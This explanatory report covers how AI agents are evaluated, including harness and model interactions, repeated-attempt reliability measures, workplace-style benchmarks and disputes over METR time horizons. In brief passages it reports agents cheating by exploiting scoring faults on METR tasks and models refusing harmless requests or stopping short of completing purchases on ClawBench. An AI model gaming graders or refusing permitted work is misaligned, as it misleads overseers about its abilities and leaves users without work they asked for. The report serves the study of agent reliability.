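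| Model and reasoning effort | Basic | Stop and report | Stop and report, scripted restarts | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 |

The one-line change added 1.4 to 7.3 points. The scripted restarts then closed 34% to 60% of the remaining gap to the specialised agent. The agent could already restart a level, and its instructions already explained when to do so, so a missing tool or missing information can't explain this part of the gap. Testing the tool or the instructions separately might have revealed no problem.

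The experiment doesn't show that poor decisions about restarting were the whole problem. After each scripted restart, the agent also received another reminder of its goal, which may have helped by itself. The extra computing may also have contributed. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, scripted restarts tripled the cost. Extra computing is a less convincing explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort, where the score rose by 7.3 points and the cost by only 11%.

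The benefit of the new instruction also depended on the domain. It raised maze scores in seven of eight comparisons, but on Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3.

### Why the model's and the harness's contributions don't add up

The first version of *Claw-SWE-Bench*, released in June 2026, seemed to show how much of an agent's success comes from its model and how much from its harness. Changing the model moved the score by 29.4 points, and changing the harness moved it by 27.4.

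Those numbers are ranges, so they depend on what the researchers included. The first covers nine models in one harness, and the second covers five harnesses with two models. Adding a weaker model would have increased the first number without changing the other models' results.

The current version of *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of seven harnesses and three models on 350 real software bugs, three times each. All the agents got the same task instructions, time limit and grader, but each harness kept its own tools, memory and hidden instructions. The gap between the best and worst harness was 24.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash and 10.2 points with each of the other two models.

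Four of the results show the difficulty.

| Faults repaired (%) | GenericAgent harness | Hermes Agent harness | Gain from changing harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 38.5 | 62.8 | 24.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 71.5 | 81.7 | 10.2 |
| Gain from changing model | 33.0 | 18.9 | |

Switching to the better model alone adds 33.0 points to the score of the weakest model-harness pair, and switching to the better harness alone adds 24.3. If the gains were additive, making both changes would give 95.8%. The actual score is 81.7%, which is 14.1 points lower. Of the total 43.2-point improvement, the model accounts for 33.0 points if the developer changes it first and 18.9 if the developer changes the harness first.

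One can average each part's gain over the two orders. *Causal Agent Replay* uses this rule, known as the Shapley value, to divide responsibility between steps. Here it would credit the model with about 26 points and the harness with 17. This is a reasonable convention, but a developer who already uses DeepSeek should still expect only 10 points from the better harness.

Some of the mismatch comes from measuring in percentage points. Hermes Agent had 40% fewer failures than GenericAgent with Qwen and 36% fewer with DeepSeek, which is nearly the same reduction. But a better model leaves fewer failures for a harness to prevent, so a similar proportional reduction amounts to fewer percentage points. Similarly, the ceiling on ARC-AGI-3 scores made it hard to tell how much retained reasoning reduced the benefit of extra effort.

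A change of scale cannot explain cases where the order reverses. The harness ZeroClaw beat the harness nanobot by 5.8 points with Qwen but trailed it by 3.5 points with DeepSeek. *When Agents Fail* reports a much larger reversal between two models on 45 software tasks, with four attempts at each. In the harness Codex CLI, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview solved 36% and MiniMax M3 solved 31%. In the harness OpenCode, DeepSeek solved 32% and MiniMax solved 63%. Harnesses also differ in how strongly they affect particular models. In *ShellBench* (2026), scores in Claude Code differed much more from each model's average than scores in OpenClaw did.

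These interactions often have ordinary causes. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that 11 of 45 attempts at hard tasks with Qwen3.8-27B ended because the model ran out of context, since the harness mini-SWE-agent never shortens its history. Two harnesses that compact the history lost at most one attempt each this way. Compacting matters only when a task is long enough to exceed the model's context limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on a larger set.

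Sometimes an agent fails only because of the format in which it must submit its work. In one Claw-SWE-Bench comparison, the same model in the same harness fixed 19.3% of the bugs when it had to write its changes as a patch, a text file listing every altered line. It fixed 71.2% when it edited the files directly and the benchmark's software produced the patch. In the first setup, 69% of the patches had formatting errors that prevented the grader from applying them. The end-to-end score of 19.3% alone would have suggested that the agent was bad at programming.

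A harness can help an agent in one domain and hurt it in another, so it can also change the agent's strengths and weaknesses. In Codex CLI, MiniMax M3 scored 87% on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long texts, and 31% on the 45 software tasks. In OpenCode, the same model scored 21% on LOCA-Bench and 63% on the software tasks. An evaluator who used only one of these harnesses would reach the opposite conclusion about which kind of work MiniMax M3 is good at from an evaluator who used only the other.

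## Uneven results on repeated attempts at the same task

An agent can complete the invoice job on Monday and fail it on Tuesday with the same model, harness and files. A language model normally picks each word partly at random. Even if a tester turns that randomness off, the output can change because of small rounding differences that depend on how busy the servers are. A different early step may lead the agent to different files or a different conclusion, and one error can then lead to others.

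Agents with the same average score can differ in how often their results change when they repeat a task. Two agents might each complete 60% of a set of tasks on average, but one might pass the same tasks every time while the other has a 60% chance of passing each task.

### Three ways to count success

Let *pᵢ* be the chance that an agent completes task *i* in a single attempt. The three usual measures are averages over all tasks:

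*pass@1 = average of pᵢ*

*pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ*

*pass^k = average of pᵢᵏ*

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. With three attempts, the agent that always passes the same tasks scores 60% on every measure. The other agent has a pass@3 of 93.6% and a pass^3 of 21.6%.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) traces pass@k to a 2021 study of code generation and pass^k to τ-bench, the customer-service test. Pass@k suits people who can easily recognise a correct result and lose little from wrong ones, such as programmers who can test several versions of a program and keep one that works. Pass^k suits an accountant who gives an agent the same job every month and doesn't check the result. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time, she has a 54% chance of a year without a failure. Pass@1 suits someone who gives an agent many different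 tasks, once each, and wants to know what share it will complete.

Testers don't know *pᵢ*, so they run each task *n* times and count the successes, *cᵢ*. They can then look at every possible set of *k* attempts. If *C(n, k)* is the number of such sets,

*pass@k = average of 1 − C(n − cᵢ, k) / C(n, k)*

*pass^k = average of C(cᵢ, k) / C(n, k)*

If an agent passes a task in four of five attempts, those attempts form ten possible sets of three. Four of the sets contain only successes, so the task counts as 0.4 in the pass^3 average. It counts as 1 in the pass@3 average because every set contains at least one success.

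Pass^k can miss progress. If an agent improves from one success in three attempts at a task to two, its pass^3 score on that task is still zero. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore also compares the number of successes on each task before and after a change.

### Everyday tasks in five harnesses

*ShellBench*, from November 2026, reports all three measures for personal errands. Its researchers sorted more than 10 million requests to AI assistants into common types, and developers built 100 tasks based on these types, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic. A typical task comes with 188 files, some of them outdated or misleading. Twelve models attempted every task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. All but one did this in five harnesses, for a total of 53,100 runs.

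OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the tasks against written criteria, typically seven or eight per task, and code tests graded the other ten. Just over half the criteria concern safety. For example, an agent may use a private calendar entry to pick an appointment but must not reveal it to the clinic. A run passes only if it meets every criterion.

That rule makes the scores strict. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 runs chose the right venue but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because the agent hadn't named all the files behind its decision, which the user had asked it to do. The judge is also imperfect. People who graded a sample of criteria without seeing its verdicts agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails.

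Agents failed a safety criterion in 15.7% of runs. GPT-6 Astra failed one least often, in 9.4% of its runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, fourth on overall pass rate, failed one in 20.6%. Even among runs that met every correctness criterion, about one in ten failed on safety. Some of these failures are omissions. For example, in the tasks chosen for public release, the safety criterion that agents failed most often requires a plan for collecting a child from school, and an answer that never mentions the child fails it.

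The table shows the four best models. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of attempts that passed, and the second is the percentage of tasks passed in all three attempts.

| Model | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4 / 47.7 | 65.3 / 52.7 | 64.7 / 51.3 | 64.7 / 54.7 | 55.4 / 37.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0 / 45.0 | 61.0 / 48.3 | 65.3 / 53.0 | 60.0 / 44.0 | 63.0 / 44.7 |
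| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0 / 46.3 | 62.6 / 49.0 | 64.7 / 50.0 | 63.6 / 48.7 | 53.2 / 35.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.0 / 48.3 | 54.6 / 41.7 | 61.1 / 49.7 | 63.7 / 51.0 | 54.1 / 33.3 |

On single attempts, Sol leads in OpenClaw, Astra in Pi and Codex, and Fable in Hermes and Claude Code. Many of the gaps are too small to mean much, since a model's score in one harness typically varies by about two points between rounds of attempts. But Fable is last of the four in Codex and leads by 7.6 points in Claude Code. These reversals don't show in the harness averages, which range only from 42.9% to 45.2% over the 11 models that ran in all five harnesses.

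Requiring three successes can change the agents' ranking again. In OpenClaw, Sol has the best single-attempt score, but Gemini, which ties for last on single attempts, most often passes all three (pass^3). Gemini's single-attempt scores in Pi and Claude Code are almost the same, yet its pass^3 is 8.4 points lower in Claude Code. Someone who needs a task done correctly every week could therefore choose a different agent from someone who needs it done once.

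### Which tasks vary

Averaged over harnesses and effort levels, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts. It passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% all three times. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be very different:

*pass@3 = 1 − 0.375³ = 94.7%*

*pass^3 = 0.625³ = 24.4%*

Astra's successes were therefore concentrated in some of the tasks. It passed about 49% of all tasks every time, never passed 25%, and had mixed results on the remaining 26%. Since its average pass rate was 62.5%, it must have passed about 15% of tasks twice and 11% once.

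These shares imply that a second attempt has about an 86% chance of passing if the first one passed and a 23% chance if it did not. One attempt at a recurring job is therefore a good guide to whether Astra can do it, though three passes in a row don't show that it will always succeed.

Three attempts per task are too few to show how many tasks Astra would pass every time, however many attempts it made. Its results are consistent with always passing 42% of tasks, never passing 22%, and passing the rest slightly more than half the time. They are almost as consistent with chances of success that vary smoothly from task to task, with most near 0 or 1. Over 20 attempts per task, Astra would pass every time on 42% of tasks in the first case but on only about 32% in the second.

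*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Astra scored 58.3% on pass@1, which measures success on a single attempt, and 46.9% on pass^20, which measures success on all 20, so most of its successes came from tasks that it passed almost every time. Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%. It passed most tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, so its results were much less stable than Astra's. Astra ranked fifth among the models on pass@1 but second on pass^20.

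A similar pattern appeared on MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks in Mac applications. According to Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw solved 73.7% of the tasks on the first try. With four tries per task, the best setup solved 85.2% of the tasks at least once and 58.6% every time. If every try at every task had an independent 73.7% chance of success, those figures would have been about 99.5% and 29.5%.

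Astra's results varied on 26% of tasks, and the judge may have caused the variation on some of them. When the ShellBench judge repeatedly graded 40 unchanged submissions, six received both a pass and a fail. Inconsistent grading of identical work lowers pass^3 and can raise pass@3.

A benchmark that runs each task once can give an accurate average, but luck partly determines which tasks it records as passed. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated tasks five times and found that, of the 24 tasks passed at least once, only 12 were passed every time. When repeated, tasks with a recorded pass tended to score lower and tasks with a recorded failure tended to score higher, so the changes cancelled out and the average hardly changed. A developer who reads only the failed runs from a single round will therefore miss some of the agent's weaknesses.

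### Whether consistency improves as fast as accuracy

The most systematic study of this question comes from Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. They used GAIA, a set of research questions that require web browsing and work with files, and the airline part of τ-bench. If *p̂ₜ* is the share of runs in which the agent passes task *t*, and there are *T* tasks, their measure of consistent outcomes is

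*C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²*

A task that the agent passes in all five runs or in none adds 1 to the sum. A task it passes in four runs or in one adds 0.36, and a task it passes in three or two adds 0.04. An agent that fails every task in every run counts as perfectly consistent, because Rabanser and colleagues wanted to keep consistency separate from accuracy.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but outcomes remained inconsistent in all the models. The researchers calculated a broader reliability score that also covers how similar the agent's actions and costs were from run to run, how well its stated confidence matched its results, and how well it handled reworded requests and faulty tools. This score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order.

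Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs differ more. A weak model can also be consistent by failing the same tasks every time, an effect the researchers mention when explaining why some models became more consistent on harder tasks.

Consistency needs no separate measure on tests that agents have nearly mastered, because a model that is always right is also always consistent. By the formula, *C* can't be lower than 0.96 at 99% accuracy or lower than 0.64 at 90%, but at 50% it can be anything from 0 to 1. Many tests of office work still need the separate measure, because accuracy on them is in the middle range, where two agents with equal accuracy can behave very differently.

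Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that grants the same refund request three times out of five. If an agent always got the same requests wrong, a company could send those to a person, but it can't do that when the failures fall on different customers each time. According to Princeton's *Key Findings*, moderate reliability may be enough when people review an agent's output, but an agent that acts alone needs much more.

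The study has important limits. It used one harness per benchmark, and it included only 26 airline tasks because 24 of the original 50 contained errors. The newest models it tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the latest.

Newer models may have become more consistent. On the 507 business tasks, GPT-5.2 had a pass@1 of 46.3% and a pass^20 of 11.8%. Astra's pass@1 was 12 points higher and its pass^20 was 35 points higher. The pass^20 figures are estimates from each task's success rate; GPT-5.2 actually passed 8.7% of the tasks all 20 times. On this one benchmark, consistency improved far more than accuracy. This suggests that slow progress in consistency isn't inevitable, though it doesn't contradict the Princeton findings, which cover earlier models and different tasks.

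### Occasional mistakes on easy questions

Models are also inconsistent on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The exam tests models rather than agents, since the model answers each question in one reply, without tools or a harness.

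The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and variants, these models' average fell to 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between how often a model succeeded at least once and how often it succeeded consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

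A drop of this size can occur even if no family of questions is especially hard. If each of four independent answers is 97% likely to be right, all four will be right 89% of the time. The five leading models each succeeded at least once in four tries on every family. Their failures were mostly occasional mistakes, whereas Astra failed a quarter of the ShellBench tasks in all three attempts.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. The overall failure rates probably overstate how often models fail at simple questions, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries. The result still shows that a model can score close to 100% and fail in ways that a regular user would encounter.

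### Why extra attempts need a way to choose

An agent's pass@k never falls as *k* increases, but a user normally wants one result. Choosing at random from *k* attempts gives the same success rate as making only one, so extra attempts help only if the agent or someone else can tell which result is correct.

Li and colleagues tested this on General AgentBench. Raising the number of attempts from one to four increased the share of tasks with at least one success by about 50% on average. They also tried three ways of using the attempts without access to the right answers. In the first, the model judged each of its attempts right or wrong. In the second, it compared attempts two at a time, keeping the better one each time, until only one was left. In the third, they used the most common answer.

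All three fell short of pass@k, and some results got worse with more attempts. Using GPT-5 as an outside judge didn't close the gap. It generally judged the models' work less well than the models themselves did, and it rejected some correct attempts even when there was only one to consider. Li and colleagues suspect that models find it easier to evaluate reasoning that resembles their own.

The researchers calculated the self-judgment scores only from correct attempts, so a model that approved everything would get a perfect score. The pairwise comparison is better evidence because it produces a single result that is either right or wrong. Newer models may be better judges.

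A simple calculation shows why false approvals matter. Suppose an agent gets a task right with probability *p*, approves correct attempts with probability *s* and wrong ones with probability *f*, and keeps trying until it approves one. The chance that the approved attempt is correct is

*P = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]*

Suppose an agent is right 40% of the time and approves 90% of its correct attempts and 30% of its wrong ones. Then 67% of the attempts it approves are correct, and making more attempts can't raise that share. If it approved only 5% of its wrong attempts, the share would rise to 92%.

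Taking the majority result of three attempts would have raised Astra's pass rate on ShellBench from 62.5% for a single attempt to nearly 64%. Astra passed all three attempts on 48.8% of tasks and two of three on about 15%. The gain is small because a majority vote corrects only occasional errors. A judge that always picked a correct attempt when there was one would raise the rate to 75.1%.

Such a judge would also change which model is the best value. ShellBench estimates that an attempt costs $0.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $1.10 with Astra, so five Sol attempts cost less than one Astra attempt. A user who could reliably pick the best of the five would almost certainly succeed more often than with one Astra attempt. If the user had to pick one at random, Sol would succeed 61.4% of the time, slightly less often than Astra.

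Agents are not yet dependable judges of their own success. Rabanser and colleagues asked their agents to rate their confidence after each task. On τ-bench, most agents' ratings were no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, by a modest amount. Ratings were somewhat more informative on GAIA.

Repeated attempts therefore help most where something other than the agent can check the work. A programmer can run a test suite on ten versions of a repair, and a mathematician can give ten proofs to a proof checker. An accountant with ten versions of the discrepancy email would have to go through the invoices herself to find the correct email, unless she had a separate program that could reconcile the invoices. She would also have to stop the agent from sending any of the emails before she chose one.

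## From benchmark tasks to real workflows

The invoice job is tidier than most office work. The accountant has put all forty invoices in one folder and said what she wants, and a program can compare the agent's list of discrepancies with the correct list. In many companies, the rule for handling credit notes would be in a chat message from months ago. Someone would have to ask the supplier about invoice 1187, and the finance manager might decide halfway through that she cares only about overdue bills. No program could check whether the email explained the problems well enough for her to act on it.

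In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) describes these differences. Tasks at work are often connected to other tasks, their goals can change, and people may disagree about whether the result is any good. METR has published its own list of differences, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, a critique of METR's time horizons. The tasks in METR's original suite involved no other agents, seldom required sparing use of a limited resource, and seldom penalized mistakes.

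### Scattered files, professional software and live websites

Three tests from 2026 restore some of these features. The first, AA-Briefcase, focuses on scattered information and unstated requirements. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (June 2026), specialists from companies such as Google and McKinsey wrote 91 tasks for four simulated multi-week projects. The agent has to produce financial models, board presentations and similar documents from nearly 2,000 files, which contain more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages. Some of the files contradict one another.

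Graders check each document against pass-or-fail criteria, some of which cover requirements that appear only in the files. They also compare pairs of documents for the quality of their analysis and presentation, where there is no single right answer.

Claude Fable 5 passed more criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of the 91 tasks. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%. Scattered information made the work harder, but it was not the only difficulty. The stronger models passed about 40% of the criteria that needed five or more files, and only about 55% of those that depended on the instructions alone.

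Scores have risen since. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, the leaderboard for a revised edition, ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first in early December with a rating of 1,811, compared with 1,781 for the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and 1,653 for Claude Opus 5, from July. These are Elo ratings, which measure models relative to one another. They show clear progress since July, but not how many tasks the new models complete without a mistake.

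The agent does each AA-Briefcase task in a separate run, so it never has to build on its own work from an earlier week. By contrast, the assignments in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) are connected, so experience from one can help with the next. The paper also describes ClawMark, a test with multi-day workflows in which the online services change between turns.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in a project led from the University of California, Berkeley, built a test called Agents' Last Exam from work projects that more than 250 professionals had already finished, often over days or weeks. The test has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. In one, the agent has to move a running cheetah from one video into footage of a different race, which involves tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours.

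The best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, fully completed 24.0% of the roughly 150 public tasks. This overall figure combines very different results, since the agent completed 38.1% of the easiest group of tasks and none of the 38 hardest. In July, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* quoted Yiyou Sun as saying the team built the exam to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027.

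The same agent had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench but completed only 23.3% of the exam tasks that an agent can attempt with text commands alone, so unfamiliar graphical software can't be the whole reason for the low scores. Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code harness. In about three quarters of them, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach, which the researchers attribute mainly to a lack of specialised knowledge. Agents often wrote an improvised script where a professional would have used a dedicated program.

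Performance on the exam also varied by field. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 had similar profiles, with average scores of roughly 55–85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, 50–55% in business and law, and under 25% in education.

In both of these tests, the agent works on private copies of files and programs. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) instead sends agents to 144 live websites. Its 153 tasks include shopping, booking appointments and applying for jobs. A browser extension intercepts the final request, such as the one that would place an order, and saves its contents for grading. Everything before that request is real, including the websites' defences against automated visitors.

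Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of eight models, completing 33.3% of the tasks. There were 68 tasks that none of the models completed. According to Neurohive's *ClawBench*, Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.5% on OSWorld-Verified.

Not all of that gap reflects a lack of skill. Many failed runs got stuck at anti-bot checks, which most people pass easily. Some models refused harmless requests, and six of the eight often reached the confirmation page but didn't press the last button. GPT-5.4, which scored 6.5%, typically gave up early, averaging 13 tool calls per task. Stopping before a purchase is a failure here because the user asked for the purchase, but the same caution could help a user whose instructions were less clear.

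Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded both its own runs and GPT-5.4's. It agreed with human reviewers on 93% of its own runs and 85% of GPT-5.4's, and was slightly stricter than the reviewers with both models.

Even these tests leave out work that is hard to check or unsafe to try. Agents' Last Exam accepts tasks that reproduce an existing video game, because a program can compare the copy with the original, but not tasks that design a new one. ClawBench excludes websites that require a code sent by phone, as well as payments that its extension can't reliably block.

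The results for Agents' Last Exam and ClawBench come from models that developers have since replaced. Scores on OSWorld 2.0 rose quickly after June, so current models would probably do considerably better on these tests too.

### How all-or-nothing scoring lowers a result

An agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of ten criteria would meet all ten on only 35% of tasks. When failures cluster in some tasks, as they did on OSWorld 2.0, an agent gets more tasks fully correct than it would if failures were independent. But Claude Fable 5 made at least one mistake on 97% of AA-Briefcase tasks.

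Agents' Last Exam reports a partial and a strict score. In each cell below, the first number is the average score and the second is the percentage of tasks with full marks. The middle group contains at least one task from each of the 55 fields.

| Agent | Easiest tasks | All fields | Hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 64.7 / 38.1 | 36.0 / 22.7 | 11.2 / 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 in ALE-Claw | 67.4 / 32.8 | 41.1 / 23.6 | 12.8 / 2.6 |
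| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 63.4 / 34.3 | 34.1 / 20.9 | 5.2 / 0.0 |

On the easiest tasks, the scoring rule affects which harness looks better for GPT-5.5. ALE-Claw, a simple harness the researchers built, has the higher average score, while Codex completes more tasks in full. Codex's lead is only three or four tasks, so it may be due to chance.

The average scores here are already fairly strict, because most tasks use what Sun and colleagues call gate-and-score grading. If the work fails a basic check first, the whole task scores zero. For example, instructions for a milling machine score zero if they would make the cutting tool collide with something, however accurate the finished part would have been.

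One technical advantage of strict scoring is that splitting a requirement into smaller ones doesn't change the score. If a tester splits "list all the discrepancies" into forty criteria, the agent still has to get the whole list right. The partial score does change, because the list now counts for much more than the rest of the email. But adding a minor requirement can lower the strict score a great deal, as in ShellBench's restaurant task, where most of the failed runs had chosen the right restaurant.

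Partial credit can overstate the usefulness of the documents that agents produce for AA-Briefcase, because some look polished but contain errors. A board member reading a well-designed presentation with one wrong revenue figure can't easily tell which figure to check.

### When a workplace mostly uses what the agent does worst

Even a test of realistic tasks can mislead an employer if it contains them in the wrong proportions. The economist Joshua Gans (2026) models this problem in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. The central result is that an organisation loses more to errors than a benchmark predicts if and only if the tasks it most often gives the system are those the system handles worst.

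Take a made-up office with four kinds of work and a benchmark that gives each kind the same weight.

| Kind of work | Agent's success rate | Share of the benchmark | Share of the office's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing spreadsheet formulas | 95% | 25% | 10% |
| Summarising contracts | 90% | 25% | 10% |
| Reconciling invoices | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Settling disputes with suppliers | 35% | 25% | 60% |
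| Overall success | | 75% | 55.5% |

If *ℓᵢ* is the agent's failure rate on task *i*, *wᵢ* the task's share of the office's work and *bᵢ* its share of the benchmark, the difference between the failure rates in the office and on the benchmark is

*Σ(wᵢ − bᵢ)ℓᵢ*

In the example, the sum is 19.5 percentage points because disputes make up much more of the office's work than of the benchmark. The sum is zero if the two mixes are the same or if the agent is equally good at everything. It is negative if the office mostly uses what the agent does well, and then the benchmark understates the agent's value.

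The mix of work can change which agent an office should buy. An agent with a 70% success rate in every task category would score lower than this one on the benchmark (70% against 75%) but higher in the office (70% against 55.5%). The mix also affects which improvements are worth paying for. Raising the success rate on disputes by ten points increases the overall rate by 6 points in the office but only 2.5 on the benchmark. Gans therefore recommends that developers report results by task category, so that organisations can apply their own weights.

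ClawBench's published categories make this possible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the Chinese model GLM-5 overall, 33.3% to 24.2%. But Sonnet scored lower on work tasks, 19.0% to 38.1%, and on developer tasks, 11.1% to 16.7%. For someone with 40% work tasks and 60% developer tasks, the expected success rates would be about 14% for Sonnet and 25% for GLM-5. The two categories contain only 39 tasks in total, so this example illustrates the calculation and isn't meant as buying advice.

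Category names can also mislead. According to Neurohive, ClawBench's developer tasks involve long procedures on sites such as GitHub and Airtable, not programming exercises, so Sonnet's score of 11.1% is weak evidence of how well it writes code. Reweighting corrects for the mix of tasks, but it assumes that the tasks within each category resemble the organisation's own.

The office could also give the agent only some of the work. If people kept the supplier disputes, the agent would succeed on 86% of the remaining work, which is only 40% of the total. Someone would have to recognise a dispute before assigning it, and an invoice that looks routine may turn into one. An office that can't sort its work in advance has to check more of the agent's results.

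### The dispute over task lengths inside AI companies

AI companies now publish figures on how often agents complete the work of the companies' own researchers. The writer Ramez Naam used these figures in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) to argue that METR's time horizons greatly exaggerate the length of tasks agents can handle in practice.

Naam calculates that agents' 80% horizon, the length of task they complete successfully 80% of the time, is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, was four hours. Naam also uses Epoch AI's index of general ability to extrapolate METR's trend to newer models, and gets horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The Google data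 cover a single period, so they can't show how fast its agents are improving.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimated success rates for two groups of longer tasks. The last two rows of the table apply METR's curve to these groups, assuming a typical task takes about 2.8 hours in one group and about 5.7 hours in the other.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
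| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% estimate for October equals Naam's partly by luck, because the calculation extrapolates far below two hours and includes none of Naam's adjustments. The difference in growth between the two horizons is more interesting. The 50% horizon multiplied by 2.6 in seven months, while the 80% horizon grew by only about a quarter. Agents became much more likely to finish long tasks, but the curve also became flatter, so the length they could handle dependably increased only modestly.

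METR's latest measurements show faster growth. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's 20 November report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a horizon would grow nearly fourfold in seven months. Public models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Naam's claim that the gap is widening therefore fits OpenAI's data at both success rates, but much more strongly at 80%.

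### Whether the two sides measure the same thing

METR times skilled people who are new to the project, whereas OpenAI's estimates are for work in its own research teams, whose members know the code and the tools. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. Dividing METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours by ten gives 2.7 hours, which is close to the 2 hours 13 minutes that OpenAI's data imply. This is the largest plausible correction, and it removes most of the disagreement at 50%, but it still leaves Naam's extrapolated 80% horizons three to four times longer than the company figures.

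METR's tasks also differ from requests inside a company, which may be vague or impossible. People have completed most of METR's tasks, so those tasks are known to be possible, and the instructions contain what the agent needs. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work and reports that agents did worse on messier ones. The agents' performance also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's ordinary work.

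METR and Naam therefore agree on much. Naam's objection applies mainly to people who treat the horizon as a forecast of what agents will do in a workplace, and METR explicitly rejects that reading.

OpenAI's figures have a selection problem of their own, because they cover the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. Researchers who see agents improve may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress. They may also keep back tasks they expect agents to fail, which would make agents look better than they are. A change in the mix of delegated tasks could move the average even if the agents stayed the same, because success rates vary widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.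 TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Success is also hard to define, both in real work and on benchmarks. TechRadar reports that work at OpenAI that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. METR has had trouble with agents that cheat, for instance by exploiting a fault in the scoring. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Estimates can be very uncertain even without cheating. For Claude Opus 4.6, Lee reports an estimate of about 14 hours with an interval of 5 to 66, and METR's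 Joel Becker told him that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

METR's November report also includes work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. Models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's researchers judged useful, and graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, and that on coding and optimisation they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

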